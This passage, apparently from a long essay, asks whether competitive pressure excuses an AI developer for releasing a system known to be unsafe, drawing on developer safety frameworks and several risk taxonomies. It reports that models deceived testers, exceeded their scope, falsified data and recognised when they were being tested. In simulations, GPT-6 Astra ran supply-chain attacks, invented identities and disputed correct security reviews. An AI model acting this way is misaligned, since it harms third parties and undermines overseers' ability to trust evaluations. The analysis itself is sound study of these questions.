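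Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a partial repair might cut the risk of A's system from 20% to 10% and so persuade A to release a system it would have kept back. The risk from A would then rise from zero to 10%. An investigator who assumes that A would have released the system either way could miss this increase.

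### Replaceable but still responsible

Suppose the two systems share one danger and B was certain to release, so the risk would have stayed at 10% even if A had held back. The test then comes out entirely in A's favour. But if A was equally certain to release, B can make the same defence. If that defence excused both firms, nobody would be responsible for a 10% risk of disaster that they had created.

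The philosopher William MacAskill uses replaceability more carefully in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He points out that if a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker saves only one more than would have been saved anyway. The same reasoning applies to harmful work. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes others worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide than it would have with someone else in the job, and the engineer could give much of the salary to charity.

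MacAskill doesn't extend this to working as a hit man, partly because there are strong moral reasons against such work whatever its overall results. The paper also ranks careers by how much good they do and leaves aside what people are obliged to do. A's managers, by contrast, want to use replaceability to show that they did nothing wrong, and they plan to keep the money.

The effects of a replacement can also be hard to work out. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that replacement happens in chains, because whoever takes the job leaves another for somebody else to fill. Similarly, if B had to serve A's customers as well as its own, it might need staff and computing power it had meant to use for its next system.

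Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, discussed the excuse in 1975, using the example of a scientist who develops chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take the job. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of ethics course notes from Pomona College, explains how Glover treats harms made up of many small contributions. In one example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. Nobody would miss a single bean, but every villager loses a whole lunch, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for one lunch's worth of harm. Dividing the shared 10% risk the same way would assign five percentage points each to A and B. But Glover meant the principle for contributions that add up, as pollution does, so it is less clear that it covers a disaster that either firm could have caused alone.

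A simpler reply is that causal influence and blame are separate questions. A regulator needs the replacement test to predict whether restraining A alone would protect anyone. Blame depends mainly on what A's managers knew and chose to do, which B's plans don't change.

American courts have decided similar cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire, and either alone would have destroyed the plaintiff's property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, even though the property would have burned without the railway's fire.

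The two questions overlap in one respect, because what A's managers believed about B is evidence of how much they cared about the public. Managers who released the system even though they expected that waiting would halve the risk showed more disregard than managers who had good evidence that waiting would save nobody. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use this excuse when they have something to gain from the act. Estimates of B's plans that A's managers produce only after someone has been hurt therefore deserve little weight.

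## Checking whether competition left the developer a choice

Firm A's managers may also say that B's launch left them no choice, even if waiting would have protected people. The replacement test can't settle this, because it measures how much harm A would have prevented by waiting, not whether A could realistically have waited. An investigator can check the claim against A's written policies and against what other developers did when they had a dangerous model ready and rivals close behind.

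Under the Model Penal Code, duress excuses a crime only when someone used or threatened unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, and a competitor's product launch falls far short of that. When people in business say they had "no choice", they usually mean that every alternative would have ruined the firm. If A would lose 8% of its customers by delaying release for three months, waiting would hurt the firm but not ruin it. If A would run out of money in six weeks, the managers' claim is much stronger. The investigator should also look for options between releasing the system to everyone and shelving it, because managers who never considered any have little basis for saying that none existed.

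### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for what to do when rivals are less careful. OpenAI's are in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Models at the "Critical" level, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development.

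OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced an exception that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

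Firm A could not have relied on this clause, because B had not yet released anything. Even if B had gone first, A might have failed the condition about overall risk. Suppose B has released a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and A relaxes its safeguards until its own system has an 8% chance. A is still more careful than B. But if the two systems have unrelated faults, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 10% to 17.2%, which is a meaningful increase by almost any standard. The clause would help A only if both systems risked causing largely the same harm.

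Staying more protective than the rival is a weak requirement, since the standard falls whenever the rival's does. If B cuts its testing again, A may cut too, provided it remains slightly more careful. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent these successive cuts, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can easily check only one condition, the public acknowledgement.

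That acknowledgement could still help an investigator. If a firm has such a clause but releases a dangerous model without invoking it, the firm has in effect said that its normal safeguards were good enough. Its managers would then struggle to argue that a rival had forced them to accept weaker ones.

OpenAI's clause seems to have been in force in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated a new model under the framework on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version. It is unclear whether the rewrite will keep the exception. A regulator should ask OpenAI about this, because a firm's written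 exceptions show which excuses it expects to need.

### Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023 and later withdrew it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, and to resume only once the safeguards had caught up.

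From version 2.0, in October 2024, a footnote made an exception to this promise. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, which is the replacement argument again. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception is closer to firm A's case than OpenAI's is, because it applies before the rival has released anything.

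Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Third, one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most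 capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The third reason isn't enough to justify going ahead. Anthropic may well be unable to build such defences by itself, but a company that can't make a model safe can still decline to train it, as the old policy required. The argument also needs the premise that pausing alone would be worse than going ahead. Anthropic included this premise in the new policy, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

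According to TIME, two commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Anthropic will match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and it will delay development, but only if its own leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Firm A is a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival, so it could describe itself as the leader or as one of several close competitors. Its managers would probably choose the description that let them launch.

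There is a reasonable argument for tying restraint to whether a developer is ahead, since a delay by the leader gives the world more time than a delay by a developer that is behind. But the replacement test supports this argument only for dangers that the rivals' systems share.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, told TIME that the change was further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that the pause commitment was meant for the moment when stopping would hurt the company and rivals would not stop. If the company drops the commitment as that moment approaches, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next promise.

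Anthropic kept some constraints. Version 3.0 requires it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and any gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry. It must also publish safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding", and grade its progress toward them. Anthropic says its earlier policy pushed it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If so, one firm's caution spread to its rivals, at least on paper, which weakens the claim that acting alone is pointless.

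Later versions changed little about competition, and Anthropic's summaries of them list no change to the terms about rivals. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, more power over outside reviews, and version 3.3, in May, mainly revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Since April, then, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause, though it rarely requires a pause. A company that has explicitly kept that choice for itself can't easily claim that competition removed it.

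### The Mythos delay

Anthropic was already using that freedom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the pause commitment. These models were unusually good at hacking. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready.

*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) describes the October post on X in which Amodei gave this account. The post lists nine decisions that he says cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote of Mythos that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said the company's biological safeguards are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it.

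The delay is strong evidence that a leading developer can hold back a valuable model for about four months and survive. It also shows that a developer has options between a full release and none. The partners could look for weaknesses in their own systems while the public waited, and Anthropic presumably learned from how they used the models.

The cost of the delay is harder to establish. Amodei was defending Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, during a backlash over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill, so he had an incentive to make the sacrifice sound large. He did not give a figure. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power or fear of being blamed for a wave of cyberattacks. If it waited partly out of fear of blame, the delay would be just as voluntary, but it would be weaker evidence that the company puts safety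 ahead of profit.

The lead did shrink during the delay. That spring the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it among the strongest models it had tried on cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. By October, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The length of Anthropic's lead therefore depends on which rival it is measured against, and a manager who wanted to launch could always choose the closest one.

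Amodei's strategy also limits how long Anthropic will wait. He calls it a "race to the top", in which the company shows others that they can build AI responsibly, and he says this works only if Anthropic is at the frontier. On that view, Anthropic would undermine the strategy if it held back so long that it lost its place there. Perhaps Amodei is right, but any company in the race could justify a launch with the same reasoning, and the more good a company believes it does by leading, the more risk it can persuade itself to accept.

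### What tests of GPT-6 Astra had found before its release

OpenAI made a different decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August 2026, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had rated any model Critical, and released Astra two days later.

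Before the release, AISI had tested whether Astra would attack outside targets when instructed only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other AI systems had recently attacked real targets this way, including in an incident involving an OpenAI system and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment so that nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

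Astra sometimes responded with a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other programs depend on. It chose an outside project, wrote the code and invented identities to submit it for review. In some runs it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, or disputed security reviews that had correctly identified the problem.

OpenAI knew about this behaviour when it launched Astra, because AISI's findings are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model on 3 September. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. OpenAI has edited the card several times since, but its change log lists no revision to AISI's results.

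AISI published its own report on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra completed full attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, stating more plainly what was out of scope cut attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

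The gap between 12% and 29.2% matters for judging what OpenAI knew. The figures may cover different scenarios or count different actions, or the gap may reflect tests that AISI ran after it sent OpenAI its first results. An investigator should find out which figure the people who approved the release had seen, and whether they had seen the comparison with Sol, because a rate more than four times the previous model's would be a much stronger warning than 12% on its own.

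### Whether the Astra release fits firm A's case

OpenAI had a case for going ahead. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security limits and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The company had strengthened its safeguards against harmful cyber actions and extended its misbehaviour monitoring to every customer whose version of Astra could use tools. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new safeguards until it did.

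AISI and OpenAI got opposite results on whether Astra keeps to its scope better than Sol. Both could be right about their own tests, since routine coding gives a model fewer reasons to attack third parties than a hard hacking exercise does. AISI also cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and might have attacked because it had worked out that it was. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because models from other companies had taken real actions outside their scope after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated.

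Apollo Research, which also tested Astra for OpenAI, found a similar problem with the reassuring results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

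Firm A had no reliable way to stop its system's damaging actions. OpenAI says it had several, but AISI's test cannot show whether they work, because AISI turned the main one off. To find out, someone would have to repeat the scenarios with every safeguard on and count the attacks that got through. The release would look cautious if the safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, but if they stopped only half, OpenAI would have released the model with a partial remedy for a serious danger it knew about.

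There is also no direct evidence that a rival drove the decision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna following Astra later in September, but speed alone does not show that a rival was the reason. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention the competitor clause or any lowering of requirements. It presents the release as meeting the company's normal standard with stronger protection than before. On the public record, the release of GPT-6 Astra was a disputed judgment about whether the safeguards were good enough, and nobody has shown that it was an unsafe release driven by competition.

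### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal story earlier that day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

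This is the closest real parallel to firm A with the opposite outcome. OpenAI cancelled a model weeks before launch, after its own tests found that the model took actions nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it, the cancellation looks less like a publicity exercise than a planned announcement would. Jain's explanation is still the company's own, and the model may also have had commercial faults.

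OpenAI probably lost less from the cancellation than firm A would from a similar decision. Customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. By the end of November they also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose hacking abilities AISI examined in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By skipping one release in a rapid series, OpenAI gave up perhaps a month or two of improvement. Firm A, as far as we know, has only one system ready to launch.

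| | Mythos-class models | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern before general release | Hacking ability | Hacking ability, and simulated attacks outside the task | Deception and exceeding its instructions |
| Decision | Four months with selected partners, then general release | Release with extra safeguards | Cancelled |
| What the developer gave up | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Computing power for monitoring | Probably a month or two of improvement |
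| Main doubt about the evidence | Amodei was answering a critic | AISI tested without the filters | OpenAI is the only source for its reasons |

The two Astra decisions also suggest that OpenAI judges each model against its predecessor. It argued for releasing GPT-6 Astra partly because the model behaved better than the one before, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model behaved worse on two tests. This standard stops behaviour from getting worse with each release, but the total danger can still rise. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do four times as much damage when it does, the expected harm doubles.

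### Whether only leaders can afford to wait

In both cases of restraint, the company was in a strong position. Anthropic believed it had a lead of several months, and OpenAI had a new flagship model on sale. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing the race. It would be unfair to conclude from these two companies that a struggling start-up could have done the same.

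How much a firm loses by waiting depends on how long it needs and how far ahead it is. If A needs four months to repair its system and is six months ahead, it can wait and still launch first. If it is one month ahead, a competitor will launch about three months before it does. Launching second need not ruin A, because customers often wait for a better product or use two at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other repeatedly without either going out of business. A's managers believed that they could never win back any customers and investors they lost, and they should have to produce evidence for that belief.

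How long a developer would have to hold back matters as well as its position. Neither company has held back a model for a year while rivals sold something similar, so there is little evidence about whether a firm could. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it reported in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It later said that the pause had hurt it competitively and that a developer which holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The 11-day pause shows that stopping is possible, but many faults take longer to fix. OpenAI was asking for limits on the whole industry when it made this point, so it too had a reason to stress the disadvantages of acting alone.

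We also hear mostly about decisions that companies publicise or journalists uncover. When a firm quietly drops a model early in development or ignores a bad test result, we usually don't find out. Two well-known cases of restraint therefore show that developers can hold back under competition, but not how often they do.

### When caution pays

The defence also assumes that caution loses customers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it doesn't have to. They accept that companies in many industries have raced to the bottom on safety, including nineteenth-century steamboat operators and meatpackers. They argue that this happened because companies could make other people bear the cost of poor safety, and because customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. In their account, the races ended once regulation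 made the companies pay.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think the link between safety and success is at least partly causal. Waymo, which had a reputation for careful deployment, became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and closed. Uber, whose test car killed Elaine Herzberg, later sold its self-driving unit.

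Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and Waymo could wait for years because its parent company, Alphabet, had the money to fund it. Regulators mattered too, since California could take away Cruise's permits. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model usually has no permit to lose. The model's failures may also be harder to see than a car crash, especially if they harm people who never bought the product. Those people, such as a hospital patient whose records vanish, cannot respond by switching from A to B.

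Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about races to use AI in particular industries than about races to develop AI methods, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. They are confident partly because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep control of it as it spreads. AISI's results for Astra give some reason to doubt that people will keep control, because the attacks came from the model rather than from a careless business that had installed it. However, the attacks happened in a simulation with the filters off.

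The history of steamboats still weakens A's defence. Under weak regulation, a careless company could undercut a careful one. Its owners could have accepted a smaller profit instead of risking other people's lives, though they no doubt felt they had no choice. Competition made care expensive, but the public could fairly demand rules to lower that expense and still blame owners who refused to pay it.

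### What firm A would have to prove

If A's managers claim they had no choice, they should be able to produce forecasts from before the launch of what A would have lost under different delays. They should also have records of the alternatives they assessed, such as a release to selected partners, as with Mythos, or added filters and monitoring, as with GPT-6 Astra. A forecast that covers only "launch now" and "lose everything" shows that they did not seriously look for alternatives. If A had a safety framework with a competitor clause, the investigator should ask why the managers did not invoke it.

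Some firms would fail if they waited. Suppose A has six weeks of cash left and its investors will not pay the next instalment until the system launches. The managers could still look for another investor, sell the company or license the system to someone with time to repair it. If none of that worked, they could close. Closing would be painful for A's staff and owners, but the threat of bankruptcy doesn't give the managers permission to endanger strangers.

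The investigator should also ask how A got into that position. The Model Penal Code denies the defence of duress to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to face it. A company that spent its reserves on computing power, promised investors a March launch and left two weeks for safety tests created much of the pressure it later blames on B.

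## Deciding whether three categories are enough

An investigator may by now have established that firm A's managers knew of the fault, that they had alternatives to a full release, and that some of the harm would have come from B anyway. A form with space for only one type of risk can't record all of these findings. Whether this counts against the three categories depends on what people need them for.

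### Covering every case and keeping cases apart

A set of categories is exhaustive if every case fits at least one of them, and exclusive if no case fits more than one. Decades of birth meet both conditions when used to sort people. The categories of cyclist, driver and train passenger meet neither when used to sort commuters, since some people walk to work and others drive to the station and then take the train. Totals that must add up to 100% require both properties. A doctor considering the possible causes of a cough mainly needs a complete list, and can still use it when a patient both smokes and has an infection.

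Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly wanted better coverage than the categories of accident and misuse gave. They advised analysts to "complement" the two with a structural perspective, and wrote that structures also cause risks that look at first like "straightforward cases of accidents or misuse". So they expected the categories to overlap, and they did not claim that the three together would cover everything.

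Later discussions used the term "structural risk" more loosely, which is partly why Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their clarifications. They treat structure as a perspective on any risk, so they don't keep a fixed list of structural risks. Taking that perspective means looking for incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do harm.

### Why structure has no fixed share of the risk

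Clarke and Whittlestone argue that if incentives can contribute to any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. They would instead ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Some arithmetic supports them. Ignoring B's system, suppose A is certain to release its own under competitive pressure but only 20% likely to do so without that pressure. Once released, the system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which repairing its fault would cut to 1%. Removing the pressure would lower the risk from 10% to 2%, a reduction of four-fifths. Repairing the fault would lower it to 1%, a reduction of nine-tenths. If these were shares of the risk, it would be 80% structural and 90% technical, which adds up to 170%. The figures therefore can't be shares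 of a single total, though each is useful to someone choosing what to fix.

An analyst can make the shares add up with a method named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, which averages the risk each change removes when it is made first and when it is made second. Together the two changes remove 9.8 percentage points of risk, of which the method attributes 4.4 (45%) to the pressure and 5.4 (55%) to the fault. But the split depends on which causes the analyst lists. Adding A's weak board as a third cause would usually change both percentages, even though the case is the same. Clarke and Whittlestone's "doesn't make sense" is a little strong, but a headline figure for the structural share of AI risk would mostly reflect which causes the analyst listed.

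The article does keep some categories. According to the article, it can still help to speak of risks that arise "mostly" from structural factors, such as competent companies with no bad intentions gradually handing control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive. Someone replying to comments on the article's behalf later doubted even this, because it is unclear what "mostly" means and harm often comes from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. In the example above, "mostly" would mean choosing between a cause that accounts for four-fifths of the risk and another that accounts for nine-tenths.

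The perspective can also make firm A harder to judge. It focuses on incentives that would influence even careful people, so a developer that knew of a fault can look much the same as one that missed it.

### A tree that ends in "willful indifference"

Other classifications put each case in exactly one category. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts society-scale AI harms with a decision tree based on accountability. Critch and Russell borrowed the idea from safety engineers, who use fault trees to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. If the answers at each branch cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints. They admit that covering every case is not enough to make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

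Suppose A's system spreads widely enough to harm society as a whole. An analyst would then work through four questions.

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? Yes, firm A. (A "no" leads to "diffusion of responsibility".)
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? Yes, A hoped for millions of customers. (A "no" leads to "bigger than expected".)
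3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? Yes, because of the test results. (A "no" leads to "worse than expected".)
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? No, so the case ends at "willful indifference". (A "yes" leads to weaponisation, by criminals or by states.)

This describes A better than "accident", "misuse" or "structural risk" does, because it conveys that A expected the danger but did not want the harm. It covers two mental states, recklessness and oblique intent.

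However, it does not separate greed from fear of rivals. Critch and Russell describe willful indifference as allowing harm as a side effect of a goal "like profit or influence". In their example, the automated testing system of a fictional company, X-corp, discovers that it can win users by leading them to cause one another problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. The story includes no rival about to overtake X-corp, and nothing suggests that its managers would have liked to stop, whereas A's managers wanted several more months. Both companies still end up in the same place on the tree, although "indifference" poorly describes A's managers, who were worried and went ahead anyway.

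The answer to the first question, whether anyone is uniquely accountable, depends on which technology the analyst asks about. A is clearly accountable for its own system. But if the analyst asks about the whole generation of systems that A, B and their competitors are bringing to market, nobody is uniquely accountable, and the case is classified as "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell's example of that type is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. The analyst considers what the creators expected only after answering "yes" to the first question, so in a case classified this way the analyst never asks what A knew. A's lawyers would therefore have good reason to argue that the "technology" was the industry's and not A's.

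### Competition as a category or an amplifier

Hendrycks and colleagues treat competition as central. Their four categories are malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, whose causes they describe respectively as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal to the AI. Their definition of the race, "competitive pressures that could drive us to deploy AIs in unsafe ways", fits firm A closely and includes the motive that Critch and Russell leave out.

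But A's case also fits other categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues. If A cannot stop the system's damaging actions, the case is a small instance of rogue AI. If A's managers overruled the safety team, it is an organisational problem, a category that includes companies that suppress internal concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss recklessness under malicious use, with the example of a research team that publishes a biology model for good reasons although others could use it to make weapons. And the race category does not depend on knowledge, so a firm that hurried and honestly missed a fault belongs there as much as A does.

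*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the causes of risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats race dynamics as one of several "amplifiers" that make all three worse. A race can give criminals powerful capabilities before security is ready, leave less time to test for misalignment, and make institutions dependent on AI before they have adapted to it. This resembles Clarke and Whittlestone's perspective, in that competition can affect any risk without being a separate kind of risk.

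Another of their amplifiers is indifference, meaning that a company knowingly accepts a risk to maintain its market position or revenue. They think competitive pressure might lead AI developers to release systems despite having found safety problems, which is almost exactly what A did. In their terms, A's case would be misalignment, amplified by race dynamics and indifference. That is accurate, but it treats the managers' decision only as something that amplified the machine's fault, when the decision is what a board or a court has to judge.

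The Ford Pinto shows how easily one event can be put in different categories. The Pinto was a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as an example of racing, because imported cars were taking a growing share of the American market and Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. Grey and Segerie use it as an example of indifference, because Ford discovered the danger, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and carried on.

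The famous story about Ford's cost analysis is less reliable than it seems. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford had prepared the analysis for federal regulators, and that it covered rollover fires in American vehicles generally. Ford's own crash tests are better evidence that it knew about the tank, and a California appeal court relied on them in 1981 when it upheld punitive damages. Ford could have both faced pressure from imports and known about the tank, but each heading records only one of those facts.

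### A misaligned system and a human decision

Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". The overlap suits a grouping based on defences. If a misaligned AI system recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, for example, they would count that as both misuse and misalignment and apply the defences against both.

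Whether A's system is misaligned or merely mistaken depends on why it does damage. A misaligned system acts "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly to mean that the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not report that reason. A's system would be misaligned if training rewarded it for finishing jobs quickly and it learned to delete any files that slowed it down. If it deleted a hospital's records because nobody had told it that they were the only copy, that would be a mistake.

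Shah and colleagues add that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, so an assessor can assess it by examining the model alone, at least for particular inputs. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, the assessor also has to look at how people deploy the system. A's system could therefore have been just as misaligned in the laboratory as it was after the launch. If A had kept it there, the hospital would still have its records, but the managers decided to release it and so exposed other people to it. Calling the system misaligned leaves open whether the managers knew about the problem and why they released the system.

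Whether that decision belongs in the structural area depends on which of Shah and colleagues' two definitions is used. Their summary covers harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented, so applying it requires the replacement test. Their fuller discussion covers harms that nobody intends and whose causes develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to respond. A's release could meet the summary definition if B was certain to release a system with the same fault, but it would hardly meet the fuller one, because B was only weeks away from release.

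They discuss race-driven deployment under mistakes instead. They think a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm in settings such as the armed forces, where competitive pressure might lead people to deploy AI "despite the risks". So knowingly releasing unsafe AI under pressure could fit at least two of their categories, neither of which concerns whether the developer knew it was unsafe.

### From structural to systemic

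The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, also uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks take the place of structural risks. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an article on the legal blog Inside Privacy, malfunctions are cases where AI systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters, while systemic risks are broader harms to society.

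The chapter has two headings under systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy, and two under malfunctions, reliability and loss of control. No heading in the chapter mentions a race between developers, so an official using these headings would file the hospital's lost records under malfunctions and have no separate place to record why A launched.

"Systemic" and "structural" differ in meaning. The systemic category mainly covers AI's effects on society, which is only one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. Grey and Segerie's systemic risks are similar, and include mass unemployment and concentrated power. Most of the structural risks that Shah and colleagues list are also effects of AI, such as companion chatbots that draw people away from real relationships, or surveillance that keeps dictators in power. Structural causes can contribute to the harm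 of a single person, as they may have in the Uber crash, and a harm can affect a whole society without being caused by a race. An official who filed A's release under "systemic" because of the pressure from B would be grouping it by its cause with risks, such as unemployment, that are grouped by their effects.

Some classifications focus on outcomes. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, lists kinds of catastrophe such as a takeover by power-seeking AI, permanent totalitarian rule and AI-assisted pandemics. The list can help readers see which catastrophes to worry about, but it has no category for a developer's decision to release a system.

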